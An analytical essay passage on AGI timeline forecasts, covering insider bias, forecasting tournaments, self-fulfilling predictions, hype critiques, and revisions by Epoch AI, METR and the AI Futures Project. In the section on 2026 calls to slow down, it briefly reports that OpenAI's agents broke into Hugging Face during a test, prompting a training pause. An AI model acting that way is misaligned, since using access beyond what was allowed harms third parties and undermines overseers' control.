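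Effective altruists have also publicly criticized short timelines. In 2025, one critic on the movement's own forum predicted that AGI would not exist on 1 January 2030 or even be close, and described the people predicting it as more like a niche subculture than a scientific community. The critic's case rested partly on puzzles that models could hardly solve in early 2025. Models have since done very well on other puzzles in the same series, but the complaint about insularity doesn't depend on those scores.

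Another critic there objected that the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had inferred AI's research ability from a few benchmarks. One of the two replied that benchmarks do not necessarily generalise to real work, that short timelines looked less likely than they had a year earlier, and that AI was unlikely to surpass people at every cognitive skill by 2030. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, and Ahmed lists his *What We Owe the Future* among the books that recruits read. She also lists *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, who later questioned whether METR's chart hides rising costs. So these two authors from the supposed canon don't make a uniform case for AGI by 2027.

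In 2023, Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to test its views on AI. It gave one of the top prizes to three economists who used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Ahmed and her colleagues regard prize competitions as one way the community sustains itself. A funder can use competitions that way because it chooses the questions and the winners, but in this case Open Philanthropy rewarded an argument against its own expectations.

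### How outsiders compare

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the views of insiders and outsiders in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI or other risks. They first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, and could earn money for persuading others. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

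In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. The gap is consistent with the suspicion that belonging to the community raises people's estimates of risk, but the experts' greater knowledge of AI could also explain it, and the tournament results can't separate the two explanations.

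In 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics thought the risk was much higher over the next thousand years, so part of the dispute was about timing.

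The two groups' final estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, although both groups had read the same material and heard the same arguments. At least one group must be badly wrong, and its members share the error. This is better evidence of correlated error than anything in the critique of the worldview, but it doesn't show which group made the error.

The tournament's shorter-term questions that now have answers include four about AI benchmarks and competitions, on which AI progressed faster than either group expected. On average, the AI experts had given a 24.6% chance to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. In one of these questions, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

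This counts against the simplest version of the charge. If enthusiasm for AGI had distorted the forecasts, the group with closer ties to effective altruism should have expected too much progress. Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters, who had fewer of those ties, underestimated it by more. But errors on four questions about the same few years of AI progress are correlated, so the questions may be little more than one independent test. Predicting benchmarks well also doesn't show that someone can judge the risk of extinction.

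Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened and expect change to be slow. This approach has worked well on political questions with short deadlines, but when a quantity doubles every few months, it can make all of them too cautious at once. People with very different backgrounds can therefore make correlated errors because they learned the same technique.

The institute's 2026 panel covers a broader range of people than the forecasting groups. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The median superforecaster's year was 2047. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

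The median date is earlier because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, and half of that probability falls by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, so the unconditional median is later. The panel's definition of AGI is also much more demanding than the AI Futures Project's milestone of a superhuman AI researcher, so the two groups' dates do not directly conflict. Even so, the dates are far enough apart that most of the panel probably rejects the idea that AGI, as the panel defines it, would soon follow a superhuman AI researcher.

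The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. METR's staff and the AI Futures Project's model also underestimated how much AI would speed up work at Anthropic in 2026. Averaging the panel's forecasts with those of the core forecasting groups would not have corrected an error they all made in the same direction.

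## Forecasts that affect what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because investors, engineers and politicians read it and may act on it. A forecast that AGI is close could attract money that brings it closer, or alarm governments enough to delay it. Sociologists call a forecast performative if it changes the outcome it describes. Better data on chips or benchmarks would not remove this problem.

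### Does technology follow its own path?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Kevin Kelly takes the idea seriously on his blog, The Technium. He describes a curve that, extended forward, implied space flight in the late 1950s and a Moon landing soon after, when even optimists expected no landing before 2000. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on schedule in 1957, and American astronauts reached the Moon 12 years later. Kelly asks whether the curve was a self-fulfilling prediction or revealed a trend rooted in technology. The Soviet programme was secret, so its engineers were hardly using the curve to coordinate with their rivals. But the two governments paid for the rockets because they were competing and wanted to win, and a trend can continue for political reasons like these that don't appear on the curve.

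A forecaster can extend METR's trend line without being a determinist, because she may expect companies to keep spending. But a reader who sees only the line can easily conclude that the trend will continue whatever anyone does.

Sociologists of expectations study how claims about the future affect what people do now. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter most before a technology has reached the market, when investors have to keep paying without proof that it is useful. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) comes from the same school, which holds that a promise can attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. Harro van Lente, one of the school's founders, added that promises create obligations. Once a funder accepts a researcher's promise, the researcher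 has to deliver, and rivals may feel they have to pursue the same goal. Expectations can also collapse, and Brown describes biotechnology as swinging between hype and disappointment.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the effects of formal models, called economics "an engine, not a camera". IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* applies the phrase to computer chips. MacKenzie's best-known case is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing stock options. Traders used it to find options that looked too cheap or too expensive, and their trades moved market prices closer to the formula's. After the 1987 stock market crash, the fit worsened again. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the more recent example of Zillow, a property website whose price predictions affect what houses sell for.

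### How Moore's law became a plan

Moore's law is the standard example of a technology forecast that helped to fulfil itself. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) shows that this happened later and less neatly than people usually assume.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. His graph had five points and showed a doubling every year. He forecast ten more years of doubling, roughly a thousandfold increase, to 65,000 components in 1975. This forecast was quite accurate. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen gradually, to about two years by 1980, as a new kind of memory chip used up the remaining gains from clever design. That chip failed, and the slowdown came almost at once. Other people later quoted a doubling time of 18 months and applied the law to computing speed.

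Mollick concludes that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another, and that the revisions made it look like a single accurate prediction. The data were also selective. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only chips near the limit of what manufacturers could make and found none in those years. In 1977 his partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without this qualification, and the omission made growth look smoother than it had been. Forecasters could make the same mistake with METR's trend if they treat it as one unbroken regularity, even though its doubling time has gone from seven months to about four.

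Moore did not think anyone had planned their business around his forecast by 1975. If he was right, the accuracy of Moore's law in its first decade owed little or nothing to its influence. Firms later began to build their production schedules around it. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Christophe Lécuyer, 2020), Intel wanted them to because it could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law and set up national and later international roadmaps, which gave the industry a direction and a timetable.

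A roadmap of this kind helps chip makers and their suppliers coordinate. A chip maker planning a factory that will open in three years needs machines that a supplier has to start designing now, and the supplier won't invest unless it expects customers. If both plan for the same date, each has a reason to be ready. Competition adds pressure, because a firm that falls behind the predicted pace expects to lose to rivals that keep up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), quotes Moore himself calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

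The coordination is well documented, but nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without the roadmaps, a question van Gerven raises in the obituary *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. Engineers could follow the timetable only while it was physically possible with silicon. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* mentions silicon's special properties along with hard work and market incentives, and denies that any of the progress was inevitable.

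The closest parallel in AI is a forecast of compute, because companies can turn it into orders for chips, buildings and power stations. A forecast of time horizons is much harder to use in this way, because a supplier who knows that models should complete 100-hour tasks by a certain date still doesn't know what to build.

### Forecasts that confirm themselves

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate from there and gives two modern examples. If a website predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, the person is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and fill it.

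In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, offered an answer to Morgenstern. A forecaster who knows how people will respond can look for a forecast that remains correct after publication. If R is the rule that turns a forecast into an outcome, she needs a forecast for which

forecast = R(forecast)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forecast affects when AGI arrives in one of two ways. In the first, a shorter forecast attracts investment and brings AGI closer, so years to arrival = 6 + 0.5 × the forecast. In the second, a shorter forecast leads governments to impose restrictions that delay AGI, so years to arrival = 18 − 0.5 × the forecast.

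| Published forecast | Arrival if it attracts investment | Arrival if it brings restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 8 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| 12 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| 16 years | 14 years | 10 years |
| 20 years | 16 years | 8 years |

A forecast of 12 years confirms itself under both rules. It would also be right if forecasts had no effect and AGI were always going to take 12 years. An accurate forecast therefore can't show whether it influenced anyone, or in which direction. An inaccurate forecast can still have influenced the outcome. Under the first rule, a forecast of 4 years is four years too short, but it makes AGI arrive four years earlier than a forecast of 12 would.

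A forecaster who doesn't know the rule might still find the right number if she could repeat the experiment, using each outcome as her next forecast. Starting from 4, she would publish 4, 8, 10 and 11 under the first rule, or 4, 16, 10 and 13 under the second, and approach 12 either way. This works because changing the forecast by one year moves the outcome by only half a year. If the outcome were 30 − 1.5 × the forecast, a forecast of 12 would still come true, but a forecaster who began at 10 would move to 15, then 7.5, then almost 19, getting further from 12 each time.

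Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020 and called it performative prediction. In their setup, the data change in response to the model that predicts them, as when a bank's credit scores affect who gets a loan and therefore who can repay one. Companies often deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data don't respond too strongly to the model's predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. A stable model looks optimal on the data its own use produces, so those data give no reason to change it, even if a different model would have done better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

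The 1954 result also requires the outcome to vary smoothly with the forecast. Suppose a government bans large training runs whenever the published forecast is under 10 years, and AGI takes 20 years with the ban and 8 without it. Any forecast under 10 triggers the ban and is too short, while any forecast of 10 or more leaves companies free to build AGI in 8 years and is too long, so no single number is right. A more statistical notion of accuracy avoids this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses one to prove that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect events, but also that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

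A forecast of when AGI will arrive could make itself true. For example, a forecast of 5 years might start a race that produces AGI in 5 years, while a forecast of 20 years might lead to patient investment and AGI in 20. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the future with more time for safety research.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of making accurate predictions. One is to learn how the world works, and the other is to steer the world towards the prediction. An AI company can steer towards its own forecast by hiring engineers and buying chips. METR and Epoch AI have far less control over the outcome, so it is more natural to suspect a company's forecast of being self-fulfilling than one of theirs.

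None of this mathematics shows how strongly AGI forecasts affect AGI. The first AGI will arrive only once, so nobody can compare what happens under different forecasts. No one has measured even the direction of the effect.

### When a warning is also hype

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that warnings of doom are as much a part of AI hype as promises of abundance. People who fear AGI and people who hope for it both present AI companies' products as early forms of something immensely powerful. Bender and Hanna think this helps sell the technology and distracts from harms that existing systems already cause, such as surveillance and worse working conditions.

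This is a serious objection to the idea that a frightening forecast must slow AI down. An investor who reads that an AI company may soon automate all research might see a danger, a business opportunity or both. But the charge of distraction assumes that the feared systems are unlikely to arrive soon, which forecasters dispute. Models have also become much more capable since the book appeared, so any part of the critique that relied on their weaknesses needs revising. This doesn't affect the question of who profits from a warning.

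*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such expectations might last. Ordinary hype creates urgency and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" rests on a promise that AGI will transform civilisation at some vague future date, so it is almost impossible to disprove now and can keep attracting investment for years. An unclear definition of AGI helps sustain it, because investors with different hopes can all support the same project. The paper also suggests that changes in AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies.

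Vague promises of AGI fit this description better than the main forecasts do. AI 2027 dated its predictions by month, and the AI Futures Project has since published several revisions, some of which moved the dates later. A group trying to keep its claims untestable would be unlikely to do this. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of any change in timelines came from funding cycles. It also groups longtermists with opponents of democratic regulation, but many of the best-known warnings about AI come with demands for much stricter regulation.

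Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks more closely at two texts by company leaders from late 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman heads OpenAI and Amodei heads Anthropic. Their essays differ greatly in style, and Amodei's is about ten times as long. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both:

- The writer denies being a prophet and then prophesies.
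- He presents AGI as the next stage of history.
- He admits some risks within an optimistic story.
- He implies that companies like his are indispensable, without discussing their commercial interests.

Barkett mainly worries that readers stop considering alternatives, such as slower development or different institutions in charge, even though nobody has argued against them. The close reading supports the claims about what the essays do but, as Barkett acknowledges, can't establish how readers responded. Two essays are also a small sample, and Barkett concedes that the similarities may partly reflect imitation or market pressure. The essays are more visions of what AGI would bring than forecasts based on data, so the findings may not apply to Epoch AI or METR.

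In a conversation published by Reboot as *the future is constructed not predicted*, one speaker makes a similar complaint about AI 2027. She says the scenario is a neat story with smooth exponentials, and would have preferred it to identify the main drivers of AI progress and explain how people could change the direction of that progress. The scenario does include a choice between slowing development and continuing the race, with an ending for each. But readers who want the slowdown learn little about what they could do themselves to bring it about.

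### What is known about money and racing

Sarma and colleagues state that optimistic forecasts drive funding, attract talent and signal regulatory urgency, which may speed up AI development. They cite Moore's law in support of the general idea, but offer no measurements for AI. Language models drafted most of their report under the direction of researchers, who also checked it, so it is better read as a summary of common views than as new evidence.

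In their report, Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals of where AI is heading, because it shows that the industry believes in near-term progress. If forecasts also drive investment, this could create a feedback loop in which one forecaster helps raise spending and the next cites that spending as evidence. The spending has some value as evidence because it buys real chips, but the second forecaster is partly counting the first one's belief twice.

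The effect could be considerable. In the five-step forecast with invented figures, AGI-related milestones came about a year later when compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold. If compute would have grown only twofold a year without such forecasts, then the forecasts would have brought the milestones they predict forward by about a year. But nobody knows how fast compute would have grown without them. AI companies also have customers and rapidly growing revenue, which would justify a lot of spending even if no one had published an AGI timeline.

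AI 2027 reached a large audience. COAI's *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026) mentions reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. The scenario also led Lunt, who thought its dates were far too early, to publish a competing forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*. titotal reported that some people had made life decisions based on it. These effects fall well short of showing that AI 2027 changed an investment or a law.

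Evidence that forecasts contribute to a race is similarly incomplete. The Epoch AI researchers who founded Mechanize went from studying AI automation to trying to bring it about. Their forecasts may have persuaded them to start the company, or an existing interest in automation may explain both the forecasts and the company. To show that METR's chart influenced an investor, someone would have to establish that she would have invested less without it, not just that it appeared in a presentation.

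It is difficult to separate one forecast's effect from the effect of everything else people hear. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* points out that informal predictions already surround new technologies when a formal study appears. Investors in AI hear from executives, rivals, journalists and their own engineers, many of whom may have reached a view similar to the forecast by using the models.

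### Calls to slow down in 2026

The use of trend forecasts in warnings is better documented. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the trend in time horizons held, AI might be able in 2027 to do tasks that take a person weeks. In September the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers under a headline warning that the pace of AI could become uncontrollable. The paper cited tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

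That same month, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Amodei and Altman, the two authors Barkett discusses, had described a future of abundance two years earlier.

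It is unclear whether the forecasts had begun to prevent what they predicted. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was already starting to happen across the industry, which is a claim about the present, not a forecast. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. The break-in is enough to explain the pause. The forecasts may have prepared people to take it more seriously, but this is an inference.

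Forecasts probably could not delay AGI by years unless governments acted. In late September President Trump said that the United States would not slow down, and he and six technology companies signed an accord that is voluntary and legally unenforceable. By then, the effect of the warnings was clearer in what executives said than in the pace of development.

### Forecasts that aim to be wrong

Forecasters can reply that preventing the outcome is sometimes the purpose of predicting it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of disease in order to prevent it. If 100 patients each have a 30% risk and treatment prevents half of the cases, 15 fall ill instead of 30. The estimates then look twice as high as they should be, although they were correct about the risk without treatment.

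Doctors can check such estimates by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, but nobody can do this for a warning about AGI. If 2030 passes without a disaster, the people who gave the warning can say it worked, and their critics can say it was never justified. Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating their conditions in advance, as the AI Futures Project did when it predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that no one deliberately slowed development. Sarma and colleagues recommend going further and making separate forecasts for different policies, which would also help decision-makers see what their choices might achieve. The conditions have to be precise, or forecasters could use a two-week pause at one company to excuse a forecast that was wrong by years.

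In a remark that Lunt quotes, Scott Alexander said AI 2027 was also meant to be concrete enough that people would reject it and write their own scenarios, as Lunt did. This strategy makes sense if the aim is a better debate, but an investor or official may remember the vivid scenario and never read the replies.

A forecast can also influence events and still be true. Engineers did put more components on each chip, as Moore's law predicted, and a customer who relied on it was right to do so whatever the reason for its success. But the influence affects how far the trend can be trusted. A trend that continues partly because companies believe in it may end when they lose confidence, when investors run out of money or when engineers reach physical limits. An investor who treats such a trend as a law of nature will be badly prepared for any of these.

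Sceptical forecasts have effects too. Sarma and colleagues note that pessimism about AI progress can reduce investment or encourage complacency. If a government accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will take decades to transform the economy, it may put off preparing for rapid job losses, which would leave it less time if they are wrong. Someone who dismisses AGI as hype is also predicting that engineers will fail to build it. Critics who ask forecasters to consider the consequences of being wrong should therefore do the same.

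## What forecasting groups have changed

Since 2025, the main forecasting groups have responded to critics by correcting errors, widening their uncertainty, replacing methods and defending their original assumptions. The groups say that critics prompted several of the corrections, but that new data prompted most of the recent changes to their forecast dates.

### Correcting errors

Epoch AI made the largest correction when it revised its FrontierMath benchmark. A model earns a point only if its final answer is correct, so a mistake in Epoch AI's answer penalises a model that solved the problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A perfect solver might therefore have scored only about 67%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, put the share of problems with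 errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. The errors therefore distorted comparisons between models less than they distorted forecasts of when a model would reach a particular score.

Epoch AI credits its own review with finding these errors, but critics prompted it to explain OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this. Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It accepted that it should have been more open with them and promised better disclosure.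 OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

Epoch AI has also tried grading models on proofs that a computer can check. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 problems that models must solve in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs. This removes the need for an answer key, but each problem still has to be translated into Lean correctly. AI translated 18 of the 68, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

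The other two groups have corrected their software. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake that had inflated recent time horizons, and the AI Futures Project fixed the bugs that titotal's critique exposed. In July 2025, Lifland moved his published median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, which he attributes to the AI Futures Project's corrected model and to METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down.

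### What METR says its chart cannot show

METR has answered many objections to its time horizons by telling readers what not to conclude from them. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa explains that horizons vary widely between kinds of work. As an extreme example, he puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Kwa also warns against delegating every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, since some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR cannot measure horizons at 99% reliability because it would need roughly 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than its whole suite contains.

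Very long horizons are hard to interpret. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with a manager's regular feedback. METR can't tell from its data which is true, because it has no tasks in which a model works with a person over several exchanges. Kwa adds that the AI Futures Project's date for full coding automation can move from 2028 to 2050 depending on how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last.

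These caveats widen the uncertainty around METR's results but do not change its method. Kwa accepts that a more flexible curve would be better for measuring horizons at other success rates. METR kept the simple curve partly because it had too few tasks to fit a more complex one, and partly because it wanted people to understand the method. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also concedes that the group had added tasks without rigid selection criteria and needed to define more clearly which work it was trying to measure.

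Kwa still defended the long-run trend, in which horizons double every six to seven months and reach one month in 2030. Later results suggest that horizons are growing faster than that. If horizons had reached a work week by late 2026 and were doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a month during 2027.

METR is also looking for other measurements. A commenter who appears to work at METR, replying under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length. The commenter adds that longer tasks would be less informative, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained. METR has said it will explore automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another way to study how much AI speeds up research.

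### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project publicly graded its own scenario, which is unusual for a forecasting group. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 100% would mean that events were happening on schedule, and 50% that they were taking twice as long, so the figure is not the share of predictions that came true.

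For example, in the scenario, the leading AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at that amount in October, six months after publication, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Some other predictions were more accurate.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
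| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Averaging the results within categories such as compute and revenue, then combining the categories, gives 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. This method is meant to keep compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, from dominating the result. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

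That choice is reasonable, but it considerably affects the forecast date. The scenario has AI fully automating coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until December 2027. The lowest of the four averages gives about April 2028 and the highest about May 2027. The forecasters also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and after adjusting for this they put the milestone in mid-2028.

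A grade also depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% time horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the AI 2027 website. AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up research scored badly for another reason. In a reply to a reader, the group explained that it had lowered its estimate of where AI had started because of METR's slowdown study, which appeared after the scenario.

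In August, AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. Faster progress may explain some of the increase, but the group says it had also dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was the SWE-bench prediction, which had been a clear miss. The two grades therefore cover different sets of predictions, so the difference between them is weak evidence of acceleration.

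The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which a survey showed had not increased. In the discussion under the August update by Lifland and colleagues, a co-author suggested that the group should perhaps have excluded this measure, because AI does not improve faster when more people notice it. That is a fair point about timelines, but it would have been more convincing had it been made before the prediction failed. The co-author accepted that readers with no other information should trust the survey over the team's impressions.

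The forecasters also graded their own qualitative predictions and found most of those for 2025 on pace. They recorded a miss for the scenario's prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026. They published their estimates in a spreadsheet, so critics who disagree with a grade can recalculate it.

### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are unusually well documented. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) goes back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of about 2070. In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060, partly because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines or had been selected for holding them.

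The table shows the date by which each saw a 50% chance of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are based on the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons given for the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than he had expected |
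| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The group's work on its first timelines model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model and METR's slowdown study |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | New METR results and faster progress in coding |

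Lifland attributes an earlier change in his forecast, from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. His account is direct evidence of the social influence that critics suspect. Those people may also have given him good arguments, so the change was not necessarily a mistake.

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had delayed its forecast. The team complained that some of these reports had compared 2027, the year it had previously considered most likely, with a new median. In episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timetable had been similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by publication that median was a year later. The complaint is justified, but readers can easily take the title AI 2027 as the central forecast.

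In the April update, Kokotajlo moved his date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the change came from new data, as METR had evaluated three more models and released a new task suite with a faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. In August, both moved their dates only slightly earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic led the group to change its forecasts again.

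These revisions went in both directions, which suggests the authors were not defending a fixed date. But dates that move by a year and a half in three months are not very precise. The gap between the two authors' forecasts has hardly narrowed since they published AI 2027, although they use the same model and data. AI Futures Project has attributed part of the gap to "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents will lead to full automation. Lifland has called the gap's persistence somewhat concerning.

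### New methods in the same framework

The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's coding-uplift method, introduced in August 2026, is a short calculation. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals:

months to automation = doubling time × log2((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Together they imply a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the date would be about April 2030. The method depends on measuring uplift accurately, but much of the evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

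Another method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The group tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland did look at results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

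Brendan Halstead, another author of the update, widened his uncertainty instead. The model gave him a 70% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, but by less than he had with the 2025 model, which was less well tested.

The group also clarified the forecast's conditions. Its documentation had implied that the dates allowed for political or other deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had assumed there would be none. All its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

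Some changes altered the structure of the forecasting model. For example, it now includes the time needed to train a new AI model before better algorithms can have any effect, which makes very fast acceleration less likely. The group says this change came from work on its own policy scenario.

Its treatment of compute changed less. The group wrote that using training compute as a single number to determine capability seemed "increasingly fraught", and its website now shows the ECI by default. But the model still calculates the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so the objections based on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments still apply. It also assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, though Lifland suspects that modelling data separately would make his dates a little later.

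### What the two camps agreed on

AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* were both represented at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where the two sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was there, then organised a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed it for AI 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor for *AI as Normal Technology*.

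Much of the two sides' agreement depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology before strong AGI, with gradual adoption and people moving to the tasks that remain. They also agree that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the world would not be normal. Both want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

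Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the AI 2027 team about whether strong AGI is likely within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build it in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because it would have to learn through slow contact with the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. The team accepts that there is an important gap between benchmark scores and useful work, but thinks it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

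In the essay, both sides thought AI might match or beat experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought it might do so even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best score by a leading model was about 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March. By September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that used features designed by OpenAI.

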